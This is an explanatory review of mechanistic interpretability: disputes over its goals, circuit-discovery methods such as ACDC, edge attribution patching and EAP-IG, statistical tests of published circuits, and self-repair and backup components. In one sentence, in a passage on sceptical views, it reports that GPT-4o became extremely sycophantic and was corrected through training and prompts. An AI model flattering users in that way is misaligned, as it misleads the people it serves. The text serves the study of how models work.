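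The team learned a similar lesson from its own work. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024. He learned more once the team tried the method on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler tools were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

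A circuit can pass this kind of test too, if it leads to a surprising prediction that comes true. Google DeepMind counts handcrafted adversarial examples and correct predictions about an intervention's effect as evidence of understanding. Wang and colleagues gave a modest example when they wrote the sentences about Mary's good day to make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* holds work on very small models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to the models people use now.

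A method can succeed for the wrong reason, which is the weakness of judging it by results. The vector that Anthropic subtracted might have contained something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility in a footnote but doesn't think it happened. Ruling it out would require knowing more about what the vector does inside the model.

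### Where Gao and Nanda disagree

Gao and Nanda agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Both think that current explanations are far from complete, and Nanda's team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, not as a waste of time. (In the summary of a podcast interview with Nanda, Wiblin goes further and describes the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead".)

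Gao and Google DeepMind disagree mainly about how to judge research progress. Gao counts a circuit that survives a stricter ablation as progress, even if it has no practical use yet. Google DeepMind wants to judge reverse-engineering by how much it helps with tasks. It argues that a lower but still non-zero reconstruction error is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how low the error has to be.

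Gao and Nanda's team also differ on whether small models are a good place to start. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, because it would teach researchers how to approach GPT-2 and then larger models. Nanda's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to use at the frontier. The team also wants results within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five. If Gao's approach worked but took 20 years, it would come too late for Nanda's team, so both could be right about the method.

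Nanda's team lists self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering because it prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions. Gao would presumably answer that an explanation of the circuit that omits self-repair is incomplete, and that a strict enough test should detect the omission.

### The wrong level of explanation

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues against looking for mechanisms at all. Meteorologists and most psychologists study higher-level patterns rather than individual molecules or neurons, because in a complex system a huge number of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part accounts for. The essay argues that AI models are complex systems too, pointing out that they often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

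Its best argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave out detail. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably be far smaller. The details left out are the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones, so on this argument even a circuit that matches the model closely on average could be useless for safety.

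The essay also cites the field's record, including a 2023 circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This is the essay's most relevant example because most of the others, such as maps that highlight which parts of an image influenced a classifier, are failures of methods that do not produce circuits.

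The essay instead recommends representation engineering, in which researchers interpret patterns of activity across many neurons and change those patterns to change the model's behaviour. The author's group has used this method to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge, so the author has a stake in the comparison.

The compression argument is weaker against a claim about one behaviour than against a plan to explain a whole model. Wang and colleagues tried to explain only how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence. The point about unusual cases still applies to their work, because their analysis could not fully explain the model's behaviour on the sentences with a repeated "Mary".

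Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue from compression but reach the opposite conclusion, though they are not replying to the essay. An equation and a starting point can reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. The world contains regularities like this, which also appear in training data, and a network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has learned some of them. So a network that generalises must, they argue, have structure inside it that is simpler than a list of its outputs. The steps by which it computes an answer already explain that answer, so researchers have to extract the explanation rather than invent one.

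This shows at most that there is something to extract, which could still be too strange for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model relies on but no human could understand, and they think interpretability depends on there being few important ones. They call this assumption Explanatory Optimism and say they offer no argument that it is true. They also admit that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, and that low-level explanations may not add up to higher-level ones, which is close to what the essay claims.

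Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is more confident. He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But he concedes that he has no success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and corrected it through training and prompts. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part.

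### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about goals, and no experiment will settle them. Others depend on facts that researchers can check.

One open question is whether the methods can find the components that ordinary interventions miss. If researchers can reliably find backups and other hidden components by looking for them, then published circuits may be incomplete, but further work can complete them. If each search still misses an unknown number of components, the case for partial understanding or for higher-level explanations gets stronger.

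Another question is whether a circuit's score rises as the circuit gets closer to what the model actually does. If so, the score is useful even if it is noisy, but it isn't useful if it depends mostly on the choice of ablation. Researchers can test this on models whose mechanism they already know.

How much rival circuits for a behaviour threaten a mechanistic explanation also depends on how different they are. Circuits that differ only in a few marginal heads pose little threat, but the threat would be serious if they shared almost nothing and implied different algorithms, especially if they led to different predictions about new prompts.

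Results may not repeat when another analyst uses other sentences, a fresh sample of data or slightly different settings. If they don't, the circuit could be real but specific to its template, as the Chinchilla result suggests, or it could be an accident of one analysis.

Gao's proposal depends on whether stricter tests are feasible. The tests would have to be practical to run on models that people care about, and some explanation would eventually have to score above zero.

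## How circuits are found, and why the search is exploratory

Most published circuits come from a search. The researchers, or an algorithm they run, try many components or edges, keep those that seem to matter, and then test what they kept. How strongly a good score supports a circuit therefore depends on how the search was done and on how many of its settings the researchers chose after seeing results.

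### Tracing by hand

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a routine that several well-known analyses share. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it, and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. Then they run patching experiments, usually working backwards from the output, and remove the parts that don't seem to matter. They repeat this with slightly different prompts or a different division "until they are satisfied" with their explanation.

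One of their examples is the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small is more likely to continue with 18 or a higher number than with a lower one. The researchers who studied this measured the probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. Their corrupted prompts used start years ending in 01, which rule out almost no endings. They traced the comparison to late MLP layers, then looked for earlier heads that pick out the start year.

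Wang and colleagues searched for the IOI circuit in the same way, using each group of heads they found as the receivers for the next round of path patching. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that path patching suits this kind of work because it can measure how components affect one another.

### ACDC: pruning one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC. Researchers still choose the prompts, their corrupted versions, the metric and the level of detail, plus a threshold τ. ACDC then works as follows:

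1. Start with the whole graph and go to the output node.
2. Take one edge into that node and replace its value with the one from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the intact model. If the increase is below τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move back to the next node, and continue to the input.

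The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. If *G* is the intact model, *H* the graph that remains and *H′* the same graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge when

KL(*G*, *H′*) − KL(*G*, *H*) < τ.

Suppose τ is 0.02 and the deletions so far have raised the divergence to 0.10. If deleting another edge would raise it to 0.11, ACDC deletes that edge. If deleting the next one would raise it from 0.11 to 0.15, ACDC keeps it. Because ACDC compares each deletion with the current graph rather than the intact model, small losses can add up over thousands of deletions.

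The order in which ACDC tests edges also matters. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results, and there is now a proof that this kind of greedy pruning can fail.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of them in the hand-made circuit, and together they covered all five of its types of component. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers with a known program built in, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but when it replaced them with zeros, it recovered one program's circuit perfectly at any threshold. On the IOI task, it missed the Negative Name Mover Heads when the metric was the logit difference, which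 makes sense because these heads lower the logit difference, so deleting one looks like an improvement. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the model again for each edge it tests. For GPT-2 small, that means up to 32,491 runs per prompt, and larger models have far more edges. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) built on an earlier idea of Nanda's and replaced these runs with an estimate of each edge's effect, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

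Take an edge from component *u* to component *v*. Write *z* for *u*'s output on the clean prompt, *z′* for its output on the corrupted prompt, *x* for *v*'s input, and *Y* for the logit difference. EAP estimates the effect of corrupting the edge as

change in *Y* ≈ (*z′* − *z*) · ∂*Y*/∂*x*.

The gradient ∂*Y*/∂*x* is the rate at which *Y* changes with each number in *v*'s input. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose *u*'s output had only two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient were (0.5, −0.1). Corruption changes the output by (−2, 1), so the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.1) = −1.1, and corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.1.

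EAP is fast because it needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The runs, one on each prompt, give the outputs of all the components. The backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients during training, gives ∂*Y*/∂*x* for every component. The researcher uses these values to calculate a score for every edge and keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores. Because the sign is ignored, the circuit can include edges that work against the right answer.

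EAP's estimates rely on a linear approximation, but the model isn't linear. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with actual patching results on a small transformer that completes Python documentation (the Docstring task). The fit was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP overstated the effects by a factor of about two. Yet across the three tasks they tested, EAP matched the hand-made circuits better overall than ACDC did. EAP can apparently rank edges usefully even when its estimates of their effects are inaccurate. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

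### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient

A straight-line estimate is least accurate where the model's response has levelled off. Suppose the logit difference rises from 0 to 4 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 4. If the activation is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. But the gradient at the clean value is 0, so EAP scores the edge at 0 and drops it.

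Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with integrated gradients, a technique that researchers already used to find which input words matter to an output. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in *m* steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

score = (*z′* − *z*) · (1/*m*) × (sum of ∂*Y*/∂*x* over the *m* blends).

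With *m* = 5, and if the activation changes linearly with the input, the activations in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 4 at the two lowest and 0 at the other three, so it averages 1.6. The score is (0 − 2) × 1.6 = −3.2, not far from the true value of −4.

Averaging also lets researchers use KL divergence as the metric. On the unaltered clean prompt, the divergence from the intact model is 0. This is its minimum, so the gradient there is also 0, and EAP would give every edge a score of 0. The blends avoid this problem because their divergence is above 0.

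Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They used five blends, so EAP-IG takes up to five times as long as EAP. EAP-IG's improvement over EAP was largest on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the edges it chose came from heads with no inputs in the circuit, and when Hanna and colleagues removed these dead ends, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP layer.

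On the IOI task, though, EAP-IG was no better than EAP. With the logit difference as the metric, both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits that used real patching scores soon passed 0.8. On a task about categories (for example, diamonds are gems), the KL version of EAP-IG reached full faithfulness, but real patching did not. Hanna and colleagues were wary of this result because the circuit may have scored well only because it left out heads that work against the right answer.

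### Why researchers explore first

Scientists often distinguish exploratory work, which looks for a hypothesis worth testing, from confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis they fixed before seeing the data. Every procedure above is exploratory; researchers who run ACDC, for example, don't predict beforehand which edges it will keep.

Theory describes what a head or an MLP layer can do, but seldom which of them a trained model uses for a given task, so it gives researchers little guidance in finding a circuit. Wang and colleagues had no theoretical reason to expect the negative or backup heads.

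Researchers can't test every possible circuit either. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which give 2³²⁴⁹¹ possible subsets, a number with 9,781 digits. Even if researchers knew that the circuit had exactly 100 edges, there would be about 10²⁹³ candidates. They have to search step by step, using each result to choose the next test. For example, Wang and colleagues could not have planned to patch into the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 before they knew that those heads write the answer.

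The drawback is that researchers make many choices while they can see the results. The prompts, metric, threshold and circuit size all affect which circuit they find, and they will tend to settle on settings that give a neat one. They can do this without being dishonest, by adjusting the settings "until they are satisfied."

Testing so many edges also produces false positives. If none of GPT-2 small's edges mattered to a task, but each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the threshold because of quirks in the prompts, about 32 edges would still pass, which is enough to draw a circuit diagram.

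Fresh prompts would expose most of these flukes, but not errors that come from the intervention itself, which carry over when researchers use the same intervention to select a circuit and to validate it. Suppose resampling disturbs the model through an edge that the intact model hardly uses. The search will keep that edge because corrupting it does damage. The circuit will then score higher on the faithfulness test with the edge included, because leaving it out would cause the same damage.

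### Current practice: a circuit for animacy

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) followed the current method but ran more checks than most studies do. They studied how models determine whether a person or a thing should come next. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by a thing, such as a storm. They applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and three newer open models with three to four billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.

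A language model supplied the nouns and verbs, which combined into 20,000 pairs of prompts. Filters for plausibility and single-token words reduced these to 9,532. The metric was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things. Punzo and colleagues chose it over two alternatives after comparing how well each metric separated the prompts, using the models' outputs. This is a mild case of choosing a metric after seeing results, because they did not compare the circuits each metric produced.

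They then kept only the pairs that a model got right, 45% to 50% of them (guessing would give 25%). For the search, they drew 500 of these pairs with a clear margin, and they set aside the rest, around 4,000 per model, for evaluation. They tried a range of circuit sizes and kept the smallest that reached 85% faithfulness. The 85% threshold comes from Hanna and colleagues, who present it as a target rather than deriving it.

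Qwen 3 needed only 1.74% of its edges, and the other models needed 7% to 13%. These sizes depend a little on the procedure. For example, Llama's circuit scored 92%, presumably because the larger sizes tested were far apart, so a somewhat smaller circuit might also have passed. Judging by the appendix, the sizes also seem to have been chosen using the evaluation pairs. If so, the 85% isn't an independent result, but the bias should be small because there were thousands of pairs and only a few dozen sizes to choose from.

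Random circuits of the same size scored about 86 to 94 percentage points lower than the circuits the search found. Searches on three different samples of 500 pairs gave circuits that shared at least 80% of their combined edges. Ablating the top 20 edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while no other set of 20 edges tested brought it below 0.58.

The circuits performed less well outside the setting in which they were found. When Punzo and colleagues took prompts from another dataset and asked for named people and things instead of common nouns, GPT-2's accuracy was 86% with the whole model and 5% with the circuit alone. For Llama, it was 94% and 17%. Changing only the prompts or only the answers usually lowered accuracy less, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 84% to 33% when only the prompts changed. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for this behaviour, not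 *the* circuit for animacy, and that a different metric or kind of intervention might pick out different edges.

### Turning the claims into hypotheses

A published circuit can serve as a hypothesis fixed in advance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies formal statistical tests to six such circuits. Two are synthetic and come from tiny transformers that the program Tracr compiled from known code. One of these reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x". The other four are the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring circuits, and an induction circuit from a small transformer.

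A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and asks whether the data are too unlikely under it. Shi and colleagues wrote three null hypotheses that describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is |P(Δ > 0) − ½| < ε. They set ε to 0.1, so the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
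- **Independence.** Once the circuit has been ablated, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is statistically independent of how well the intact model does on it. Any remaining link suggests that some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those. Each real edge had to beat more than 90% of them.

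The tests used a 5% significance level. The minimality test divided that level by the number of edges tested, so that testing many edges would not raise the chance of a false alarm.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
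| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

So the two synthetic circuits passed everything, and the two circuits from GPT-2 small passed nothing.

The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit is ideal. A pass means only that there was not enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, so a test with too little data would pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

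A failed test can also be weak evidence against a circuit. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. The independence test could fail a good circuit if, say, common names raised the scores of both the intact model and the ablated model.

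The failures on minimality are more informative, because Shi and colleagues followed them up by removing edges from the published circuits, starting with the least important. The Greater-Than circuit could lose about half its edges and the IOI circuit about a fifth with little change in faithfulness. Both circuits therefore contained many edges that weren't needed for the task as measured.

Two further tests reversed the burden of proof by requiring the circuit to be more faithful than random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This result is weaker than it sounds, because removing a random 10% of the edges will usually remove something essential, but it does rule out the idea that these circuits are arbitrary.

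Shi and colleagues also checked whether ablating a circuit does more damage than ablating the same number of random edges. It did for all four discovered circuits when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but not always when they came from the whole model. When the ablated values were replaced with resampled ones, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the IOI or the Greater-Than circuit. This did not happen when they were replaced with zeros. They conclude that the damage from an ablation isn't enough to judge a circuit.

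### Held-out prompts and ways to fail

The simplest confirmatory step is to score a circuit on prompts that were not used to find it. Conmy and colleagues did this on the induction task, and Punzo and colleagues set aside most of their pairs for it. The test is stronger when the new prompts differ more from those used in the search. The animacy prompts all came from one template and the same lists of nouns and verbs, so a bridge that is "inspected" in the search may well be "inspected" again in the evaluation, with only the contrasting verb changed. Punzo and colleagues recommend stronger tests with words or whole subject areas absent from the search.

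Researchers can also say in advance what result would count against their claims. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets such a standard for the related question of whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused that answer. The models in the study answered multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, though the models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

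Under the standard, each kind of positive result has a control that could overturn it. For example, if a few components seem to carry the effect, the researcher compares them with others of the same type, in the same layer and of similar general importance. If those carry the effect equally well, the original components may affect everything the model writes and have no special link to the expert's opinion.

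Eftekharizadeh also fixed the measurements, controls and decision rules before looking at the data for the final analysis. One part of the questions was used to develop the methods, another to settle the remaining choices, and a third for the final analysis, which was run only once. Where to intervene in the model had to be chosen without looking at the effects of intervening there, since otherwise one could try every layer and report the one that worked.

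In the three main models, every favourable result failed its control. The most striking case was a direction in one model's activations that predicted the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95. Changing the activations along it had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction, which many researchers would have accepted as confirmation. But when Eftekharizadeh used the same procedure to fit a direction to scrambled labels, changing the activations along that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A fourth model passed on one measure, but that result is hard to interpret because the edits along the real and control directions differed in size.

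The study doesn't test circuits for tasks like IOI, but its scrambled control would apply to them too. A researcher could run EAP-IG on pairs of prompts that differ in some way unrelated to the task and measure how faithful the resulting circuit is. Conmy and colleagues did something similar when they ran their algorithms on "reset" networks as a control for trained ones. Two older methods they had adapted for comparison could still produce apparently good circuits in the reset networks when the methods replaced activations with zeros. This suggests that those methods are prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

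Under Eftekharizadeh's rules, a positive result can be claimed only if it passes its control. A failed control means only "not established", because the model might use the information by a route that nobody tested. Researchers in this field rarely fix so much beforehand, although one group has even pre-registered a study of how much analysts' choices affect the results.

### Replication, and what exploration is good for

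Independent replication would catch errors that a single team's checks miss, but little has been done. ACDC's recovery of the Greater-Than circuit counts as a partial replication by another method, but it wasn't blind, because Conmy and colleagues used the published circuits to judge which settings worked.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how small networks learn the multiplication rules of mathematical groups. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that their methods made direct comparison impossible. Lan and colleagues also point out that failed replications and small corrections often exist only in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where most readers of the original paper will never see them. They propose a public platform to collect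 these, which could eventually lead to agreed guidelines. Second Look Research, a separate project, aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work.

Lan and colleagues think the field was right to start in a free-form way while nobody knew what good practice looked like, and that there is now enough experience to begin setting standards. The IOI work supports the first point. With the averages that Wang and colleagues first used for ablation, the heads that detect the repeated name seemed to hardly matter. If they had committed to that ablation in advance, their test would have been properly pre-specified, but they would have wrongly concluded that those heads were unimportant.

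Exploration can therefore be a good way to get a hypothesis, provided that someone then tests it on new data. Such tests are easy to run on circuits, because anyone with the model's weights can rerun the experiment and use a template to generate as many new prompts as needed.

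## Components that interventions miss

New prompts can expose edges that don't belong in a circuit, but they are much less useful for finding components that the search missed, because a head that seems to do nothing on one set of prompts will usually seem to do nothing on the next. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small only because they removed three other heads at once. Researchers have since worked out why single patches miss such components and built methods to look for them, but they now disagree about whether the heads really act as backups.

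### Why testing one component at a time misses causes

Patching relies on the idea that C causes E if E would not have happened without C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis.

The definition gives the wrong answer when an effect has several causes that are each enough on their own. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this definition neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. By the definition, Suzy's rock didn't break the bottle, because the bottle would have broken without it.

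The table below uses invented numbers to show the effects of patching two heads, A and B. The noising columns give the fall in the logit difference, and the denoising columns give the rise.

| How A and B combine | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Denoise A | Denoise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: A adds 3, B adds 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| AND: the model needs both to reach 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
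| OR: either one gives 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Preemption: A adds 4, and B adds 3 only if A is gone | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cancellation: A adds 3 and sets off B, which subtracts 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Noising misses heads joined by OR, and denoising misses heads joined by AND, as in the earlier toy circuit. Mueller therefore recommends patching in both directions.

Denoising also misses B in cases of preemption. B is inactive on the clean prompt, so inserting its activation from that prompt into the corrupted run doesn't restore the answer. Noising also makes A look minor, although A supplies the whole answer in the intact model. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation finds the primary component and misses only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is an imperfect substitute. If B added 4 instead of 3, noising would miss A too.

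Mueller gives another example of the problem in the last row. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker. It both created the danger and prompted the escape, so its effects cancel out. Similarly, head A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the output, while patching A changes nothing in either direction. An edge intervention would detect A, because it can corrupt what A sends to the output without corrupting what A sends to B.

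Missed components matter for explaining how a model builds up to an answer. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small open model, found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. It included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the measure instead of the logit difference, and found features that detect single numbers, which feed into others that detect lists of numbers and then increasing lists. The search also found features for bracketed citations, which probably reflect the sample of text more than the task, so this method can add irrelevant features to the circuit.

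Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown exact overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components with similar roles usually add up, so each component has some effect of its own. But researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed some cut-off, so they treat smaller effects as if they were zero.

Interactions considerably change how the heads in GPT-2 small rank. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a preprint, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that head 9.9, a Name Mover, has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads on the IOI task, at 2.58, but ranks only twelfth by noising, at 0.29. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising. However, denoising leaves eight of the nine Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction Heads out of the top 26, whereas noising puts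 all nine in. These heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and restoring one of them in a prompt with no repeated name has little effect.

The same heads can help or hurt performance depending on which other heads are active. Ablating the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed.

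Tests on artificial models may not reveal any of this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, and 99 of them had no measurable interactions between a component and the rest of the model. A discovery method can do well on models like these without accounting for such interactions.

### How much models repair themselves

Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 and the IOI task. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and found that later layers compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which counts against Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout is the cause.

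In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The repair was partial, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. They thought it unlikely to have a single explanation.

Rushing and Nanda found that layer normalisation could restore up to 30% of a removed head's direct effect. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model converts it into logits. If removing a head shrinks the stream from length 10 to length 9, the rescaling makes every other contribution about 11% larger than before, without any component changing what it does. They also found small groups of late MLP neurons that normally counteract what a head writes and do so less once the head is removed, an effect they called anti-erasure.

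In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three Name Movers raised the eight backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this increase mattered, they removed the Name Movers again while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing the backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, only about half of the increase in their contribution, presumably because other components compensated for them.

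### Combining noising and denoising

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the different blind spots of noising and denoising to classify edges. They treat each component that receives edges as a gate, which can be AND, OR or ADDER (their word for additive). They run a discovery method once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the two lists of edges:

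- An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

To find the final circuit, they search for a set of edges that minimises the sum of the noising error and the denoising error. This search works with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The researcher doesn't need to know any part of the circuit beforehand.

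The classification makes sense on the IOI task. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect, and removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Almost all the edges into OR gates came from heads with the same role, as one would expect of interchangeable parts, while the edges into AND gates came from heads with different roles.

Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing one found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. With Edge Pruning on the IOI task, 1,000-edge circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by about 90 more edges than the combined ones did. This is evidence that noising picks one edge of an OR gate more or less arbitrarily.

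Chen and colleagues measure completeness by how much removing the circuit damages the model, whereas Wang and colleagues compare how the circuit and the model respond to the same knockouts. A circuit that includes only one edge from each AND gate can do well on Chen and colleagues' measure, because removing that edge disables the gate, but it couldn't perform the task by itself.

The combined circuits are also no more faithful than the ones from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to show that they are better. The classification depends partly on the search. Chen and colleagues give both lists the same number of edges, so an edge near the cut-off can easily land on only one list. On the same model, ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while Edge Pruning produced mostly ADDER edges.

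Neither list would include a backup that is inactive in the intact model. Head 10.2 is fairly close to this case. From Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures, its noising effect is 0.05 and its denoising effect about 0.12, but ablating it after the Name Movers are removed lowers performance by 0.31.

### Removing the primary components first

Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation (CoAx) is designed to detect silent backup components. The researcher supplies a set *S* of primary components, such as the three Name Movers, and CoAx measures how much the effect of every other component grows when *S* is ablated.

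Write *z*₀ for the intact model's logits, *z*(*u*) for the logits after ablating a candidate *u*, *z*(*S*) for those after ablating *S*, and *z*(*S*, *u*) for those after ablating both. The score is

comp(*u*) = size[*z*(*S*) − *z*(*S*, *u*)] − size[*z*₀ − *z*(*u*)].

The first term is the effect of ablating *u* in the damaged model, and the second is its effect in the intact model. The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. A shift that raises all logits equally therefore has size zero, and computing the score doesn't require specifying the correct answer. Each candidate needs only two ablated runs per prompt.

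Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on the intact model alone can, in general, distinguish backup components from useless ones. Their proof constructs a model in which the two behave identically until another component is disrupted. For example, a toy model could output *s* + *b* + *n*, where the primary *s* is 4, the backup *b* outputs 4 − *s*, and *n* always outputs 0. Both *b* and *n* then output 0 until *s* changes.

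| | Intact model | After removing *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Output of *b* | 0 | 4 |
| Output of *n* | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating *b* | 0 | 4 |
| Effect of ablating *n* | 0 | 0 |

In the intact model, *b* and *n* have the same activation, the output is equally sensitive to both, and ablating either changes nothing, so any score based only on these three facts ranks *b* and *n* equally. Once *s* is removed, one more ablation is enough to distinguish them.

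A second proof shows that, with three primaries, the change in a candidate's effect after removing all three equals the sum of seven interactions: one with each primary, one with each pair, and one with all three together. Researchers therefore don't need to measure each interaction separately, but they can't tell from the sum which one is responsible.

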